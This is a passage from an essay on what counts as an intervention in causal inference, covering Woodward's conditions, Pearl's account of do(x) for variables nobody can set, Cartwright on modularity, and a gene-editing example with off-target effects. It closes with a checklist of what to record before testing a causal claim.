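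They therefore propose to call a representation causal, for a stated reading and a stated set of interventions, if some causal model of it correctly predicts the effects of every action that counts as one of those interventions. Sometimes a coarser representation meets this standard when a finer one doesn't. Suppose X3 = X1 + X2 + noise, and the available actions set X1, X2 or both. Under the reading in which we check only the target, an action that sets both also counts as an intervention on X1 alone, for which the model wrongly predicts that X2 will keep varying. If we replace X1 and X2 with their sum, the model predicts X3 correctly under every action. The same replacement fails for LDL and HDL because they have different effects.

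The definition is too weak to be a training goal by itself, because a representation that is always zero also satisfies it. Training would need further requirements, for example that the representation keep most of the information in the data.

### Evidence about the action itself

The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, raises a related worry about Pearl's definition. If an intervention on X must leave intact whatever mechanism connects X to Y, we seem to need to know about that mechanism before we can use the intervention to find out whether X causes Y. Woodward instead sets four conditions on an action I that changes X:

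1. I alone determines X, which no longer responds to its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

His example of a failure is an inactive drug that still helps patients through a placebo effect. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery even when the experimenter decides who takes it, because giving the drug affects recovery through the placebo effect and not through the drug itself.

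These conditions still use causal language, and Woodward accepts that they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. But none of them requires knowing whether X causes Y. To test whether B causes A, Sofia would need to know whether Omar's second action reached A by a route that bypassed B. She inferred that it had from the change in A, which is the result in dispute. She could have asked what Omar did instead. If he had turned a valve with a single pipe leading to B, the change in A would have been evidence against her.

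Jørgensen and colleagues object that Woodward's approach leads to a regress, because establishing what the valve does takes further causal knowledge, which must come from somewhere. Woodward replies that people do learn about causes from experiments, so there must be some way to recognise an intervention without already knowing its effects. Both points seem right. The conditions are good practical guidance, and drug trials are blinded largely to satisfy the second condition, but experimenters still have to take some facts about the action on trust.

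### Variables that nobody can set

For some variables no suitable action exists. No experimenter can directly set a person's race, obesity or cholesterol level, so critics of the do-operator ask what do(X = x) could mean for such variables. One complaint is that do(X = x) is ambiguous. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) notes that an exposure has no single effect when different ways of shifting it have different effects. For totals such as cholesterol, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that do(A = a) leaves open which values the components take and whether they still respond to their own causes.

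Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, answers the other complaint, that the effect of an impossible action has no empirical content. He considers a linear chain I → X → Y, where I is a feasible action such as a new diet, X is a variable nobody can set directly, and Y is life expectancy. A one-unit change in I changes X by *a*, and a one-unit change in X changes Y by *b*. If I affects Y only through X and there are no hidden common causes, the effect of the diet on life expectancy is *a*·*b*.

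Although nobody can perform the intervention that b describes, b helps predict the effects of interventions that people can perform. If b is close to zero, no diet will prolong life much by changing X. Once researchers have estimated b from a study of one diet, they can predict the effect of another by measuring only its effect on X. If the study gave b = 0.8 and a new diet has a = 0.5, the new diet should raise Y by 0.4. If the scale is chosen so that a is at most 1, b is also the most that any diet could raise Y by changing X.

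A researcher can also test claims about do(x) indirectly. Suppose a hidden factor affects both I and Y in the chain. Passive data alone cannot refute this model, but Pearl's formulas give an estimate of the effect of I on Y. The researcher can assign I at random and compare the result with the estimate. If they disagree, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

Pearl's argument shows that do(x) has empirical content, but it doesn't settle disputes like the one between Omar and Sofia. He writes that if an action changes Y by more than the model predicts through X, much of the difference must be due to side effects. Suppose the new diet raises Y by 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.4. The extra 0.2 might be a side effect, or the estimate of b might be too low. If someone always blames side effects, no result can show them that their estimate of b is wrong. Pearl also assumes that b is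 a single number and leaves compound variables to a separate paper. But in the stylised cholesterol model, b would be 2 for a diet that changes LDL and −1 for one that changes HDL.

Woodward partly agrees with Pearl. His example is the moon's effect on the tides. Any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, so an action that meets his conditions for an intervention may be impossible. He still accepts the causal claim because Newton's theory reliably predicts what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. This defence requires a well-tested theory, which a newly learned representation does not have.

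### Mechanisms that cannot change separately

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions the assumption behind the do-operator that each mechanism can change without the others. In *Modularity* (2001), she calls a system modular, roughly, if each effect has a cause that produces no other effect in the system. She thinks this looks like a special and probably rare situation, though some theorists treat it as a feature of every causal system. She also argues that causal systems differ too much for one method to suit them all. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she rejects the thesis of Woodward and Daniel Hausman that our concept of a causal law implies that each separate effect can be manipulated independently.

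When one motor drives two of a robot's joints through a belt, no command to the motor will move one joint and leave the other still. An engineer can still write an equation for each joint and delete either equation on paper. If Cartwright is right, some systems have no action that corresponds to do(Z2 = 3).

This limits which factors representation learning can separate, since even methods that allow several targets at once need some environment that changes one factor of a pair without the other. Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on interpreting language models, explain that if the available changes to a text always alter its sentiment and topic together, the learned factors will represent neither separately. They conclude that what a researcher can identify depends on how the system can be made to vary. A joint factor for sentiment and topic may still predict well if every future action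 also changes both.

### A gene edit with a second target

These problems can combine in gene editing. Suppose an edit lowers the activity of gene G by 1, as intended, and a process T changes one for one with G. The learned model predicts that T will fall by 1, but T falls by 2. The researcher also measures a drop of ½ in the activity of another gene, H, and each unit of H contributes 2 units to T.

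H may have changed because the editing tool cut H as well as G, which biologists call an off-target effect. In that case the action was an intervention on two variables, and the model may be correct. Or the tool may have cut only G, and H changed because G regulates it. In that case the action was the intended intervention, and the model is wrong because it lacks an arrow from G to H. The activity measurements are the same in both cases, so a researcher who discards every sample in which H has changed repeats Sofia's mistake.

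The researcher can sequence the DNA of H to look for a cut, which would be visible whatever the causal graph looks like. The researcher can also edit G with a second tool that targets a different part of the gene and is unlikely to make the same stray cuts. If H still falls by ½, regulation by G becomes the better explanation.

During training, a method that assumes each action has a single target may build an unintended intervention on another variable into its learned factors or graph. If different tools cause different unintended interventions, the researcher can use a method that allows several unknown targets.

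### What to write down before collecting data

A causal claim can fail only if the researcher decides beforehand what the action is supposed to be. The record should include:

1. The action in physical terms, including the tool, dose and duration, and which variations count as the same action. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) makes a similar demand of anyone who models total cholesterol. A model may be accurate for a short list of diets that have comparable effects on LDL and HDL, and much less accurate for diets in general.

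2. The intervention that the action stands for, with its kind and all its targets. If the targets are learned factors, the researcher should also save the trained encoder and leave it unchanged, because retraining it on the new data could hide a failure.

3. The grounds for discarding a sample. These should rely on evidence about the action, such as DNA sequences or a motor's log, and never on whether the outcome matched the prediction.

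4. The other actions that the claim covers. A model tested only on edits of single genes may not predict the effects of a drug.

5. The predicted result, with a margin of error, and the result that would count as a failure.

For the gene edit, the researcher might record a prediction that T will fall by between 0.8 and 1.2, and a rule that samples can be discarded only if sequencing finds a cut outside G. If T falls by 2 in the remaining samples, the claim has failed. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the model or the interpretation of the action is wrong. The researcher may still suspect a stray cut at a site that nobody sequenced, but checking that site is a new experiment, and the claim counts as failed until someone does it.
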